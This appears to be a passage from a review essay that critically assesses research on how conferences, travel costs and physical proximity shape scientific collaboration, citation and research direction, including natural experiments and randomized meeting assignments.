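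That doesn't show that moving a meeting makes it more or less influential. A new city draws some scientists and loses others, and firms may cite the people they meet instead of those they miss. Baruffaldi and Poege accept that their results could partly reflect this shift in citations. They also don't separate the effect of the move from the effects of other changes from year to year, such as new organisers, sponsors and papers. A better test would be a meeting that had to move at short notice, after its organisers had settled the programme.

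### Cheaper fares between home cities

*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) studies the arrival of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, on routes between American cities. Fares on these routes fell by 17 to 19 per cent. From a directory of more than 20,000 academic chemists, Catalini and colleagues identified 758 pairs who worked at least 200 miles apart, published together at least once between 1993 and 2012, and gained a Southwest route in that period.

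Joint papers increased by about 66 per cent after the airline arrived, with a plausible range from 30 to 110 per cent. Before that, the average pair produced only one joint paper every nine years. Among mathematicians, who rarely need to share equipment, the increase was about 28 per cent.

An airline may choose to serve cities whose universities are growing, and that growth could itself increase collaboration. Catalini and colleagues found no increase in collaboration before the airline arrived, and none when they gave pairs random arrival dates. But the number of joint papers jumped in the year the airline arrived. Even with chemistry journals' short median delays of three to ten months between submission and publication, that leaves little time to do the research. Some of the early increase probably came from people finishing projects they had already begun.

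The 66 per cent figure applies to people who collaborated at some point. The increase was about 17 per cent across all chemistry papers co-authored between pairs of American regions, which is a better guide to how cheap flights affected the field.

Cheaper travel may also have changed the kind of work that chemists did. Joint papers roughly doubled among pairs from different branches of chemistry and rose 40 per cent among pairs from the same branch. Mathematicians showed no such difference. The chemists' joint papers also used more keywords that were new to the literature, but this estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. The regional data give firmer evidence that novel papers increased, but do not clearly show that they increased faster than papers in general.

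Some long-distance collaboration also replaced local collaboration. When both members of a pair were more productive than their departments' average, the number of papers they wrote with less productive local colleagues fell by about half. Counting only long-distance papers would not have shown this loss.

These results are more about visits than conferences. A cheap flight between two chemists' home cities lets them work side by side, but conferences usually take place somewhere else. Catalini and colleagues also assume in their theoretical model that scientists already know of their possible partners, perhaps from an earlier conference. The study shows that meeting in person helps distant partners produce papers, but it doesn't show how they find one another.

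### Laboratories that moved within a campus

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) more directly examines how people find partners. In 1996 a French research report on asbestos and cancer led the government to ban the material from public buildings. The Jussieu campus in Paris was full of asbestos, and clearing it from 1997 to 2014 forced laboratories to move in five waves, often at short notice and with little say in where they went.

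Catalini traced 39,527 publications from the campus between 1980 and 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248. Only 0.4 per cent of pairs published together in a typical year, but sharing a building made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to do so. Most of the increase came from pairs in distant subjects, whose members would be less likely to meet at the same conferences or read the same journals. Moving laboratories apart caused no detectable fall in collaboration, presumably because their members already knew one another.

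Laboratories that came to share a building became more similar in their keywords and in the literature they cited, even when Catalini excluded the papers they had written together. Proximity therefore affected research direction independently of co-authorship. This effect seems to have depended on continuing contact, because laboratories that the moves separated became less similar in both respects, although they kept collaborating.

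This is a reason for caution about short meetings. Catalini notes that temporary contact may work less well than the years of proximity he studied. The economist Robert Solow recalled that having an office near Paul Samuelson's drew him from statistics towards economics, but he credited regular conversation. If a conference interests a scientist in a new topic, that interest may fade afterwards unless the conversation continues.

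The main threat to the study is that laboratories may have had more influence over their new locations than they said. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as others. During the moves they were only 14 per cent more likely, a difference that was not statistically significant, as one would expect if they had lost most of their choice of neighbours. Collaboration also showed no sign of rising before two laboratories became neighbours.

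New neighbours did not make the campus as a whole more collaborative. During the moves, the share of affiliations on a laboratory's papers that belonged to other campus laboratories fell by about 2 percentage points, while work within laboratories increased. Catalini suggests that the new neighbours may have been worse matches than those the laboratories would have chosen.

### Visa-free travel to China

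In December 2023, China began to let ordinary passport holders from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Malaysia enter without a visa for up to 15 days. It added more countries in stages. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (Cai, Liu and Wang, 2025) compared 15 countries that gained visa-free access by July 2024 with 66 that did not. For each country, it counted the arXiv preprints that had authors both there and in China, month by month from July 2023 to November 2024.

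Their main estimate of 0.134 (standard error 0.047) corresponds to roughly 14 per cent more joint papers. They also found more direct flights and foreign visitors.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the extra papers to new visits. Papers increased significantly in the first month after the policy took effect, before many people could have travelled to China, met a partner, done the research and posted a paper. Diplomatic relations also influenced which countries joined the list, and warmer relations could have encouraged collaboration in other ways. Cai and colleagues found that a country's output of papers and patents did not predict when it joined, but this does not rule out an effect of diplomacy.

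The result also depends heavily on countries that publish little with China. At least half of the monthly observations had no more than one joint paper. To handle the many zeros, Cai and colleagues used a transformation that counts a rise from zero papers to one as much as a rise from 100 to about 241. The estimate is 0.243 for countries with weaker research systems, but only 0.085, and not statistically significant, for those with stronger ones.

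One of Cai and colleagues' checks appears to contain a mistake. When they replaced their data with papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, they reported the same estimate, standard error and measure of fit as before, to three decimal places. This is very unlikely with different data, so the check adds little support until someone explains the match.

The policy had a smaller effect where Chinese and foreign scientists already wrote more conference papers together, and Cai and colleagues conclude that conferences partly substitute for visa-free visits. But the countries with many joint conference papers are likely to be those with strong research systems, where the policy had little measurable effect anyway. Conference papers are also a poor record of travel because, as Cai and colleagues suggest, the co-authors may have worked together online.

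Visa refusals that kept authors away after a conference had accepted their papers would be a closer test, because the programme would stay the same. The comparison would still be misleading if the people refused visas mostly had less money or less secure jobs, because their papers might have attracted less attention anyway.

### The boycott after the First World War

The longest interruption began in 1914, when the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. A boycott continued the division until 1926. Organisers kept scientists from the Central countries out of international conferences, and many Allied associations expelled them. The Solvay Conferences, small invitation-only meetings for leading physicists, joined the boycott in 1921 and 1924, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*, but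 the mood had changed by the 1927 meeting.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited recent research from abroad less often. The titles of papers from different countries also became less similar, by a statistical measure of how words occur together. This suggests that scientists in different countries diverged in their research directions as well as their reading.

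To estimate the harm, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign research with those who had relied on leading domestic research. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, and its work introduced fewer new scientific words. Iaria and colleagues report that losing access to better research did more harm: productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

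War might have harmed the first group more for reasons unrelated to access to research, for instance if their fields lost more people or money. LSE Business Review's summary of the study, *Should Chinese citizens be kept away from sensitive research at US universities?*, reports that citations also fell between foreign countries in the same camp, but much less than between the camps. General wartime disruption should have affected both, so the extra fall between camps is somewhat better evidence of the effect of separation.

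Scientists in the two camps lost access to one another's journals, associations and meetings during the same period, and they published less in each other's journals, so the result still does not isolate the effect of conferences. The greater loss among those who relied on the very best work could mean that they missed conversations with the people who produced it, or just that they could not read it. If scientists regained access to journals from the other camp before they were invited to its meetings again, the years from 1919 to 1926 would give a better test of conferences than the war years.

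## Attendance lists compared with people who stayed away

Storms and wars rarely determine who attends a conference. The best record of who met is usually the attendance list, so researchers have to compare the people on it with people who could easily have attended but didn't. The Gordon Research Conferences suit this approach because complete lists survive for many of them. They are also much closer in form to a specialist workshop than to the political scientists' annual meeting.

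### A week off the record

Scientists apply to attend a Gordon conference, usually with an abstract of their work, and researchers in the field choose among the applicants. Gordon Research Conferences kept the week-long format for 2026, scheduling its meetings from Sunday to Friday, and still asked for unpublished research.

To encourage people to share such work, the organisers forbid recording and bar attendees from citing the conference in their papers, according to Frontiers of Science's *A Distinctive Operating Formula*, a historical essay on the conferences. Some of what people learn there will therefore never appear in a citation.

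The organisers tried early on to find out whether the format worked. *Functional informality* (Kotsou, 2023) describes how monitors sat in on meetings and scored them, and attendees filled in questionnaires. A committee used the results to decide which conferences to continue and whom to invite. Monitors and attendees liked blunt questions, and some found sessions without them dull. They approved of sport, but not of poker, heavy drinking or the presence of scientists' wives, whom they blamed for distracting people from science at meals. They hardly mentioned women scientists.

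In 1957 the committee admitted that its criteria were "by necessity quite subjective". They measured how closely a meeting matched the organisers' idea of a productive one, not what attendees did afterwards. Later evaluations relied mainly on a survey during the meeting, and a response rate below 80 per cent could put a conference at risk of cancellation. Such a survey can show whether people enjoyed the week and thought the talks were new, but not whether they changed their work after going home.

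### Who else could have been there?

Chai and Freeman studied what people published after attending any of 15 biology conferences held between 1992 and 1995, on subjects such as cell death and salt tolerance in plants. They used the attendance lists to trace 1,254 attendees in a database of life science papers.

They had hoped to compare these people with others the organisers had accepted but who did not come, much as Staudt and colleagues did with the Dagstuhl seminars. The conferences' managers had privacy concerns, so Chai and Freeman had to build a comparison group from the roughly nine million authors in the database. For each attendee, they looked for people whose papers over the previous five years had the same three leading subject keywords. From these, they chose the one or two closest in years since first publication, number of papers, number of co-authored papers and citations.

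The resulting 2,016 non-attendees had records very similar to those of the attendees. The attendees had published an average of 3.4 papers a year and the non-attendees 3.6, and both groups had been publishing for about 13 years.

Researchers with similar publication records can still differ in how likely they are to attend. Some non-attendees may have applied and been turned down, and others may have known few people in the field. Some attendees already belong to the same social circle, and such people tend to write together with or without a conference.

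The study could also understate the conferences' effect. Most Gordon conferences meet every two years, but Chai and Freeman had only one list for each subject, so someone missing from the 1992 list may have gone in 1990 or 1994. The study therefore measures the effect of attending one particular meeting, which could be much smaller than the effect of having the series at all.

### Who wrote with whom afterwards

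Chai and Freeman counted each person's co-authored papers in the five years before the conference and the five years after. They also counted papers written with people on the attendance list. For non-attendees, they used the list from the conference their match attended.

They then used three instrumental variables to predict who would attend: distance to the venue, career stage, and similarity to the average attendee. The table compares their estimates with and without these instruments. An "earlier tie" is a joint paper with an attendee in the five years before the conference.

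| Outcome | With instruments | Plausible range | Without instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All co-authored papers | +2.1% | −1% to +6% | +1.3% |
| Papers with attendees, everyone | −1.8% | −9% to +6% | +41% |
| Papers with attendees, people with earlier ties | +19.5% | 0% to +43% | +38% |
| Papers with attendees, people without earlier ties | +9.4% | +5% to +14% | +1,050% |

The estimate in the last row is much smaller than the estimates without instruments mostly because it uses different units. Chai and Freeman write that the instruments, which are meant to correct for selection, shrink the effects by several orders of magnitude. But in the models with instruments, they also added one to each person's yearly count of papers before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. The 9.4 per cent is therefore an increase in the number of papers *plus one*, while the estimates without instruments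 refer to the number of papers itself. If somebody's average goes from 0.1 joint papers a year to 0.2, the number of papers has doubled, but the number plus one has risen only from 1.1 to 1.2, or about 9 per cent.

A rough calculation puts the two estimates on the same scale. After the conference, attendees without earlier ties wrote about 0.2 papers a year with other attendees. If that was 11.5 times the rate for similar non-attendees, as the estimate without instruments implies, the non-attendees wrote about 0.017 such papers a year. Adding one to both figures gives an increase of about 18 per cent at most, compared with 9.4 per cent with instruments. So using instruments may have halved the estimate, not reduced it a hundredfold.

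The effect of selection is clearer in the results for everyone. Without instruments, attendees seem to have written 41 per cent more papers with one another than they otherwise would have. On the scale used for the estimate with instruments, that increase is at most about 13 per cent. The estimate with instruments is slightly below zero, and the upper end of its range is 6 per cent. If the instruments are sound, careful matching on publication records was not enough to remove the effect of selection.

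Chai and Freeman found positive effects only after they split the sample into people with earlier ties and people without them. It is odd that attendance had a positive effect on both groups but no measurable effect on everyone together. One possible reason is that attendees were more likely to start with ties to one another, and such partnerships tend to fade. This fading would lower the average change among attendees and could hide new partnerships.

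### Old partners and new ones

The 19.5 per cent increase for people with earlier ties is the weaker of the two positive results. It is barely statistically significant, and it may have begun before the conference. Chai and Freeman report that yearly averages for this group were similar among attendees and non-attendees for the first three years of the study period, and that attendees pulled ahead over the next three. The conference came in the middle of the ten-year period, so much of this gap seems to have opened before it took place. Some people probably attended because a joint project was already going well.

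Nobody in the other group had written with an attendee before, so it can't have this problem in the same form. But Chai and Freeman read too much into the average of 0.2 papers when they say that about one-fifth of these attendees ended up collaborating with others. A smaller number of attendees who each wrote several papers would give the same average.

They also found that coauthors on attendees' papers with one another lived farther apart than coauthors on attendees' papers with non-attendees. This makes it less likely that the increase came from colleagues in the same department, and it fits the evidence from the cancelled political science meeting, where collaboration between institutions fell most clearly.

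Chai and Freeman held the number of publications constant when they estimated the effect on all co-authored papers, so they were in effect testing whether a larger share of people's papers had co-authors. About 80 per cent of the papers already did. The estimate could be close to zero even if the conference led attendees to write more papers of every kind. The lack of an effect could suggest substitution, but the study provides very little evidence about whether attendees did more research.

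Junior scientists (those within ten years of their first paper) wrote 64 per cent more papers with fellow attendees than senior scientists did, after adjusting for differences in output and earlier ties. They were also less likely to attend. Chai and Freeman conclude that juniors benefit more because established scientists have less need of introductions. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only people who attended. Younger scientists may form more new partnerships whether or not they attend a conference, so showing that they gain more from attending would require comparing them with young scientists who stayed away.

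Among people whom nobody at the conference had cited before, attending also increased citations from the other attendees by 28.4 per cent, again measured on the number of citations plus one. This is weak evidence that attendees used one another's ideas, because it depends on the same instruments as the co-authorship results.

### Are the instruments any good?

The three instruments predict attendance well, but they are valid only if they affect collaboration through attendance alone. Chai and Freeman's results give reason to doubt this, because distance, career stage and similarity all predicted how much people wrote together even among attendees. Attendees who lived one standard deviation farther from the venue, for example, wrote 9 per cent fewer joint papers.

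Chai and Freeman take this to mean that some people get more out of a conference than others. The same pattern would appear if those people would have collaborated more with that circle anyway, which would make the instruments invalid. A sample of only attendees cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Distance from the venue can also affect collaboration in ways other than through attendance. Eleven of the 15 conferences were in New Hampshire and two were in Rhode Island, so biologists who lived near the venue often lived near Boston, among many other likely attendees. They might have collaborated more even without the conference, which would make it look more effective than it was. Chai and Freeman acknowledge that the choice of location was not random. They checked their results by allowing separately for the six conferences in Plymouth, New Hampshire, but this does not account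 for the number of biologists who live nearby.

Career stage probably biases the result in the other direction. Senior scientists were more likely to attend, and senior attendees coauthored less with one another, after allowing for output and earlier ties. If they would have formed fewer new partnerships anyway, the method understates the conference's effect. Chai and Freeman's comparisons of change over time also depend on young and old scientists' collaborations having followed the same path over ten years. That is hard to believe when one biologist has just started a laboratory and another is close to retirement.

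Similarity is the least convincing of the three. Chai and Freeman scored people on how many of six characteristics fell within the middle half of the range. These included their numbers of past collaborations and collaborators. So Chai and Freeman used past collaboration to help predict attendance, then assumed past collaboration had no direct effect on later collaboration.

They could have estimated the effect separately with each of the three instruments. If distance and career stage gave very different estimates, either at least one of them would be invalid or the conference would affect different kinds of people differently. They report results only for the three together, so we can't tell whether the errors cancel out.

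Chai and Freeman accept that their findings partly reflect people using the conference as a path to collaborations, "rather than a purely causal impact". Their most believable result is that small conferences bring together some people who had never worked with each other, though the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

### Attendees' subjects after the conference

The study also measures research direction, which is unusual in research on conferences. It uses the subject keywords that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine attach to every paper, so researchers can't make their papers look more fashionable by choosing different keywords.

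Chai and Freeman defined each conference's theme as the most frequent 10% of keywords in all its attendees' earlier papers. After the conference, an attendee's papers contained an average of about 15 of these keywords a year.

People who were one standard deviation more similar to the average attendee shared 8.4 per cent more keywords with the theme. Junior and senior scientists did not differ. People who lived farther away shared slightly fewer keywords with the theme. Chai and Freeman call this result significant, but the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

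None of this shows that anyone changed direction, because Chai and Freeman compared attendees only with one another, and only after the conference. Their similarity score also partly depends on how many of the conference's keywords a person had already used. People who worked on the theme before the conference would probably tend to work on it afterwards anyway.

They could have run a much better test with the same data. They had already used keywords to select the non-attendees, so they could have measured how much each group's papers overlapped with the theme before and after the conference. A larger increase among attendees would have been real, though imperfect, evidence that the conference affected research direction. Without that comparison, they have little basis for telling managers that conferences "impact the subsequent direction of R&D activities".

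Their interviews give one example of the kind of change they had in mind. A British molecular biologist recalled that his or her group had a theory but no confidence in it. After a speaker from Harvard talked about something quite different, the group decided the theory was worth a few experiments. The story is believable, but the keyword measure could easily miss such a change, since the group was testing its own idea and may have kept publishing under the same headings. The measure would also miss someone who picked up a rare technique from another attendee, because it counts only the conference's most common subjects.

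### Scientists who reviewed grants together

Scientists choose when to attend a conference and often know who else is coming. They have less control over whom they meet on the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. *The Effect of Temporary Co-location on Knowledge Flows* (Tham, 2018) uses the timing of service on these panels to estimate whether meeting makes scientists more likely to cite each other.

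An official recruits the reviewers for each panel, which covers a subject such as brain injury and epilepsy. Three reviewers assess each application and present their views, and then the whole panel discusses it. Permanent members serve four-year terms and meet three times a year.

Suppose one scientist serves on a panel from 1998 to 2001. A second joins in 2000 and sits with the first for two years, or about six meetings. A third joins in 2002 and just misses the first. All three have the expertise to serve on the same panel, but only some pairs meet. Tham limited the study to pairs who served within three years of each other and assumed that the exact timing of their service was unrelated to how their citations would otherwise have changed.

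The data cover 235 panels between 1992 and 2010, averaging 29 members each. Tham matched more than 14,000 of the 19,000 reviewers to their publications and counted how often each pair of reviewers cited each other, from ten years before they first served together to ten years after. Comparing each pair with its own past controls for lasting differences between pairs, such as how closely related their subjects are.

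In the abstract of *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, Tham reports that citations between pairs increased after they served together. The effect lasted up to ten years and was larger for pairs who had met more often. Tham graphed the results but gave no summary figure for the size of the increase, and later listed the study as research in progress, with slides instead of a paper. The study is therefore better evidence that meeting has some effect on citations than of how large the effect is.

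The timing may not be as random as the design requires. Officials need a panel that covers its whole subject, so they may replace a departing cardiologist with another cardiologist. Pairs who just miss each other would then tend to have more similar expertise than pairs who overlap. Comparing each pair with its own past corrects for this only if citations between close specialists and between distant ones would otherwise have followed the same trend.

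Officials sometimes try people out as temporary members before giving them a permanent place, so some pairs who seem not to have met may have done so. This would make the measured effect too small.

Tham concludes that familiarity with another scientist matters, not just awareness of their work. The larger effect of repeated meetings fits this, but there are other explanations. Panel members spend their meetings discussing the same applications, and those who serve together for longer have more chances to hear about relevant work. They may also cite each other out of courtesy. One reviewer, a clinical cardiologist often surrounded by engineers, described having to defend and explain cardiology to the rest of the panel. This is a good way to spread knowledge, but it is more than most people have to do at a conference.

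Tham left collaboration and changes in the similarity of two scientists' writing for future work. The results therefore concern how ideas spread, not research direction. They also come from much more contact than a single workshop provides, since even two permanent members who overlapped for only one year would normally have had three meetings together.

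## Experiments on who meets whom, in person and online

Tham's panel study depends on the assumption that the timing of reviewers' service was as good as random. Experimenters at Harvard Medical School in 2012 didn't need that assumption, because they used random numbers to decide which scientists would spend part of an evening in the same room. The organisers of Scialog, a series of meetings for early-career scientists, use an algorithm to sort participants into discussion groups, which is close to random assignment but not the same.

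Nearly all of these studies compare pairs of people who went to the same meeting, so they can show whether an encounter affects who works with whom. They give much less evidence about what would have happened if the meeting had not been held.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran their experiment within a real grant competition. Harvard offered up to $800,000, mostly in awards of $50,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Such work usually requires collaboration between people who understand the machines and people who understand the diseases. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia.

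The experimenters randomly assigned each of the 402 participants to a night they could attend and to one of four rooms. Each room held 28 to 43 people, each with a poster describing their idea. Half stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked round, and then they swapped. People from different rooms could mingle during a 15-minute break, and everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. The main difference between same-room pairs and other pairs was therefore the chance to talk at length.

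Applications were due about five weeks later. Pairs who shared a room were 75 per cent more likely to apply together than pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms (0.28 per cent compared with 0.16 per cent).

That figure is based on very few collaborations. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, about eight more than would have done so at the rate for pairs in different rooms. If four of the nineteen had not applied, the estimated increase would have been only about 35 per cent.

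Boudreau and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent. But they describe their basic estimate as significant only at the 10 per cent level, so its 95 per cent interval must include zero, which the reported one does not. Their standard error implies a range from about −10 to +160 per cent. Sharing a room probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show how much.

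The extra applications came entirely from people in the same clinical area, such as oncology or neurology. The numbers of pairs in this table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages in the published article.

| Pairs who applied together | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 (1.3%) | 9 of 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of 17,590 (0.14%) |

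Boudreau and colleagues say the rate for pairs in the same clinical area rose from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent. But 0.94 seems to be the increase in percentage points, not the final rate, which would make the effect larger than they say. Sharing a room made no difference for pairs from different clinical areas. It also didn't help pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician more than other pairs, although the competition was meant to combine those two kinds of knowledge.

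They suggest two explanations: even specialists in the same area knew little about one another's current plans, and people with a common background find it easier to turn a conversation into a project. Both seem plausible, and both imply that a brief meeting mostly connects people who already work on similar subjects.

Pairs who had published together before were almost 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, while sharing a room added about 0.1 points. Having posters next to each other made no detectable difference, but there were so few collaborations that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, as could the study of sessions at the cancelled political science meeting.

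The experiment also can't show whether the rooms increased total collaboration. Every application needed at least two people, and two-thirds of applications included only one person from the symposium, so many applicants found partners elsewhere. Someone who applied with a person from their room might otherwise have applied with a colleague who wasn't at the symposium. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and other pairs. Boudreau and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such events make scientists more productive.

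### What the same scientists published later

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane and colleagues followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018, leaving out 2012 because work published that year had probably begun before the symposium. Participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people faced each other at close range, and the team counted contact of at least a minute as a conversation. Many badges failed, so the study covers 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

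Besides co-authorship and citations, the team used the same library keywords as Chai and Freeman to measure whether scientists took up each other's subjects. A keyword counts as transferred if one scientist had used it before the symposium and the other used it only afterwards. Two people can pick up a fashionable subject independently, but random assignment should make this equally common among same-room pairs and other pairs.

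The next table gives the average effects of sharing a room, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome for a pair, 2013–2018 | Average | Effect of sharing a room |
|---|---|---|
| Later keywords transferred between them | 3.7% | +0.11 points (0.10) |
| Joint publications | 0.031 | −0.007 (0.014) |
| Citations of each other's work | 0.27 | −0.07 (0.07) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The room may still have had an effect, since the estimate for joint publications is compatible with anything from a complete loss to a rise of about two-thirds. But the 75 per cent increase in joint applications was not followed by a detectable increase in joint papers.

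The article's main findings are for smaller groups of pairs and estimate the effect of talking rather than of sharing a room. Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points. Lane and colleagues use the room as an instrumental variable for conversation, which in effect multiplies each room effect by about eight. This method is valid only if sharing a room affected outcomes solely through recorded conversations. But people could also learn from reading a poster or from a chat too short for the team to count, so the estimates for conversation are probably too large.

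The most convincing of these findings is that conversation raised the share of transferred subject keywords from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent among pairs who already had between 3 and 11 keywords in common. That is about six keywords per scientist, roughly the number attached to a single paper. Pairs with fewer or more keywords in common showed no clear effect. It makes sense that people learn most from someone whose work they can follow but don't already know. The 2019 draft of *Engineering serendipity* contains nearly the same result, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on small choices in the analysis.

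The co-authorship result is much less certain. According to the abstract, talking led to 1.2 more joint papers among pairs with some overlapping interests. "Some" overlap means that the pair's clinical areas partly matched, because at least one of them had proposed an idea that spanned two areas. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs, or about 300, had this partial overlap, and perhaps 80 of those shared a room. The plausible range for the effect is −0.2 to 2.6 papers, which includes zero.

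This result also depends on how the team classified people. In the draft, the team recorded only whether two scientists were in the same field or different ones, and found no gain in joint papers. They predicted there that people in the same field would publish together most, but in the published article they predicted that those with partial overlap would. Because the finding appeared only after both the categories and the prediction changed, it needs a new test before anyone designs a meeting around it.

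The abstract also states that pairs from the same field who talked cited each other "between three and seven times less", but those figures are differences in the number of citations, not ratios. The model behind the figures predicts that same-field pairs who talked made an average of −2.2 citations to each other, which is impossible.

A direct comparison of same-field pairs is more believable. Those who shared a room cited each other about 0.4 fewer times over six years than those who did not (standard error 0.17). Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists with similar expertise see each other as rivals and avoid giving credit. Conference organisers tend to assume that contact spreads ideas, and this result would count against that. But a few pairs who cite each other heavily can dominate such an average.

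The two Harvard studies also seem to differ on who benefits. People in the same clinical area gained most in grant applications but showed no such gain in later papers. Lane and colleagues argue that a deadline a few weeks away favours familiar partners, while longer projects favour those with different knowledge. They may be right, but both patterns involve so few pairs that the contrast could easily be due to chance.

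Another result is weak evidence of a change in research direction. Lane and colleagues report that 21 per cent of same-room pairs published in imaging journals, against 6 per cent of other pairs. The test they report implies only about 60 observations, so the comparison probably covers just the pairs who published together. Sharing a room may have affected which pairs did so, which means random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Everyone had also attended a symposium on imaging, so if the evening as a whole drew people into the field, a comparison between rooms would miss that effect.

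### Assigned groups at the Scialog meetings

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a non-profit American funder, runs the Scialog meetings to start new collaborations. At each one, about 50 early-career scientists spend three days with about 10 senior ones. The organisers assign them to discussion groups of roughly ten people and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants choose their own teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money. A typical meeting produces 20 to 35 proposals, and RCSA funds five to eight of them.

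*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied the first meeting in each of four series. Around one in twenty of the 4,897 possible pairs submitted a proposal together.

They measured contact as the length of a session divided by the number of people in the group, since each person has less time to speak in a larger group. Half an hour in a group of four counts as 7.5 minutes, and ninety minutes in a Harvard room of 35 people would count as less than three minutes. Pairs who went on to form a team had 63 per cent more contact than pairs who did not, equivalent to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four.

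On its own, that is only a correlation. The algorithm tried to mix disciplines, research methods and genders, and to keep apart people who already had professional connections. Any of these could also affect who wants to work together.

Zajdela and colleagues therefore compared one meeting's real schedule with others the organisers could have used, since the algorithm had produced many that met its aims about equally well. They combined 50 versions of the larger discussion groups with 50 of the small groups to get 2,500 possible schedules, and calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under each. If the groups had no influence on who teamed up, the real schedule should have given collaborators about as much time together as a typical alternative. It gave them more time together than over 99 per cent of the alternatives, and the only exceptions had exactly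 the same small groups as the real schedule.

This is good evidence that the small groups influenced who teamed up, though weaker than the article's statistics suggest. Zajdela and colleagues report that the result would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, but the 2,500 schedules aren't independent. They contain only about 50 arrangements of the small groups, and the real one came top, which would happen by chance about once in 50 times.

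The choice of schedule was not strictly random either. The organisers picked one from the algorithm's near-equal options using other criteria, which the article does not specify. If they chose a schedule because it put together people who seemed likely to get on, the test would overstate the groups' effect.

Among people who did not know each other beforehand, sharing a small group raised the estimated odds of teaming up 8.7-fold. The chance was about one in eight (odds of about 0.15) for those who shared a group, and about one in sixty for those who did not but could have under another schedule. Neither contact nor earlier acquaintance significantly affected whether a proposal won funding.

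They also built a mathematical model of how teams form, by analogy with a chemical reaction. In its simplest version, the probability P that a pair will team up changes over time as follows:

dP/dt = S × (I/Imax) × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − I/Imax)

Here, I is the current intensity of contact and Imax is the highest possible intensity. S is the rate at which contact strengthens the tie, and W is the rate at which the tie weakens without contact. The probability rises while two people share a session and falls afterwards. The preferred version of the model adds a memory, so that a pair with enough contact settles at a permanently higher probability. If that is right, one long conversation could achieve more than several short ones whose effects each fade.

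The version of the model with memory fitted the data better than seven alternatives. But the researchers set its parameters separately for each meeting, using that meeting's own results, so the fit doesn't show that an organiser could use the model to predict the next meeting.

Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, compared 52 teams of three that formed at these meetings with 113,908 possible trios that did not. Half an hour together in a group of three was associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team, compared with 2.4 times for half an hour of contact between just two of the three.

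Any particular trio is very unlikely to form, so even the larger figure means a rise from about one in 20,000 to one in 900. Zajdela and Landry say their results are not causal evidence, and they did not repeat the test with alternative schedules. Their finding that time as a trio matters most is plausible, but they overstate its precision because their regression treats the trios as independent, although each participant belongs to more than a thousand of them.

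### Money for new teams, and a trial of attendance

Scialog participants have a strong reason to find a teammate before they go home, because proposals can win money. The organisers also rule out some pairings of people who have already worked together. Around 88 per cent of participants at in-person meetings submit a proposal, so the 8.7-fold effect of the discussion groups is mainly on the choice of partner. It would be a mistake to expect a similar effect at a meeting where people can leave without one. Three of the study's six authors also worked for the funder.

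Organisers often only count the teams that form. *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) describes a three-day hybrid meeting on digital twins, which are computer models of a particular patient or organ. More than 200 people took part, and more than ten interdisciplinary teams formed. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those people would have found each other anyway. People also meet distant collaborators in other ways. Zajdela and Landry cite a 2015 survey in which one in six collaborators who worked in different places had met at a conference.

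The American Economic Association has tested the effect of attendance itself by using a lottery to choose which applicants to admit to its CeMENT workshops, which mentor women early in academic careers in economics. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) found that women admitted in 2004 had on average three more publications after five years than those turned away. A 2020 follow-up found that participants were more likely to have stayed in academia and to hold tenure at a highly ranked department.

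These results suggest that a short event can have lasting effects on careers. But CeMENT gives junior researchers advice and feedback from senior economists in small groups, which is more than most conferences offer. An increase in publications also doesn't show that the researchers changed topics.

### The same meetings on a screen

The pandemic forced Scialog online in 2020, so the same organisers ran similar meetings in both formats. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by members of the same research group, compares five virtual meetings with four in-person ones, with 573 participants in total.

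Zajdela called the switch to virtual meetings a "rare natural experiment" in Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022). The switch had an outside cause, but much more than the format changed. Virtual meetings lasted two days instead of three, participants had a week afterwards to write their proposals, the topics differed, and everyone was living through a pandemic. Comparisons between groups within each meeting are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between the virtual and in-person meetings as a whole.

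Accounts of the main result differ slightly. In RCSA's summary, Zajdela says that assigned discussion had "a similar effect on team formation" in person and online. According to the article's abstract, it mattered significantly more online. Northwestern University reports that collaborators had about 1.6 times as much assigned contact as other pairs at in-person meetings, and about twice as much at virtual ones.

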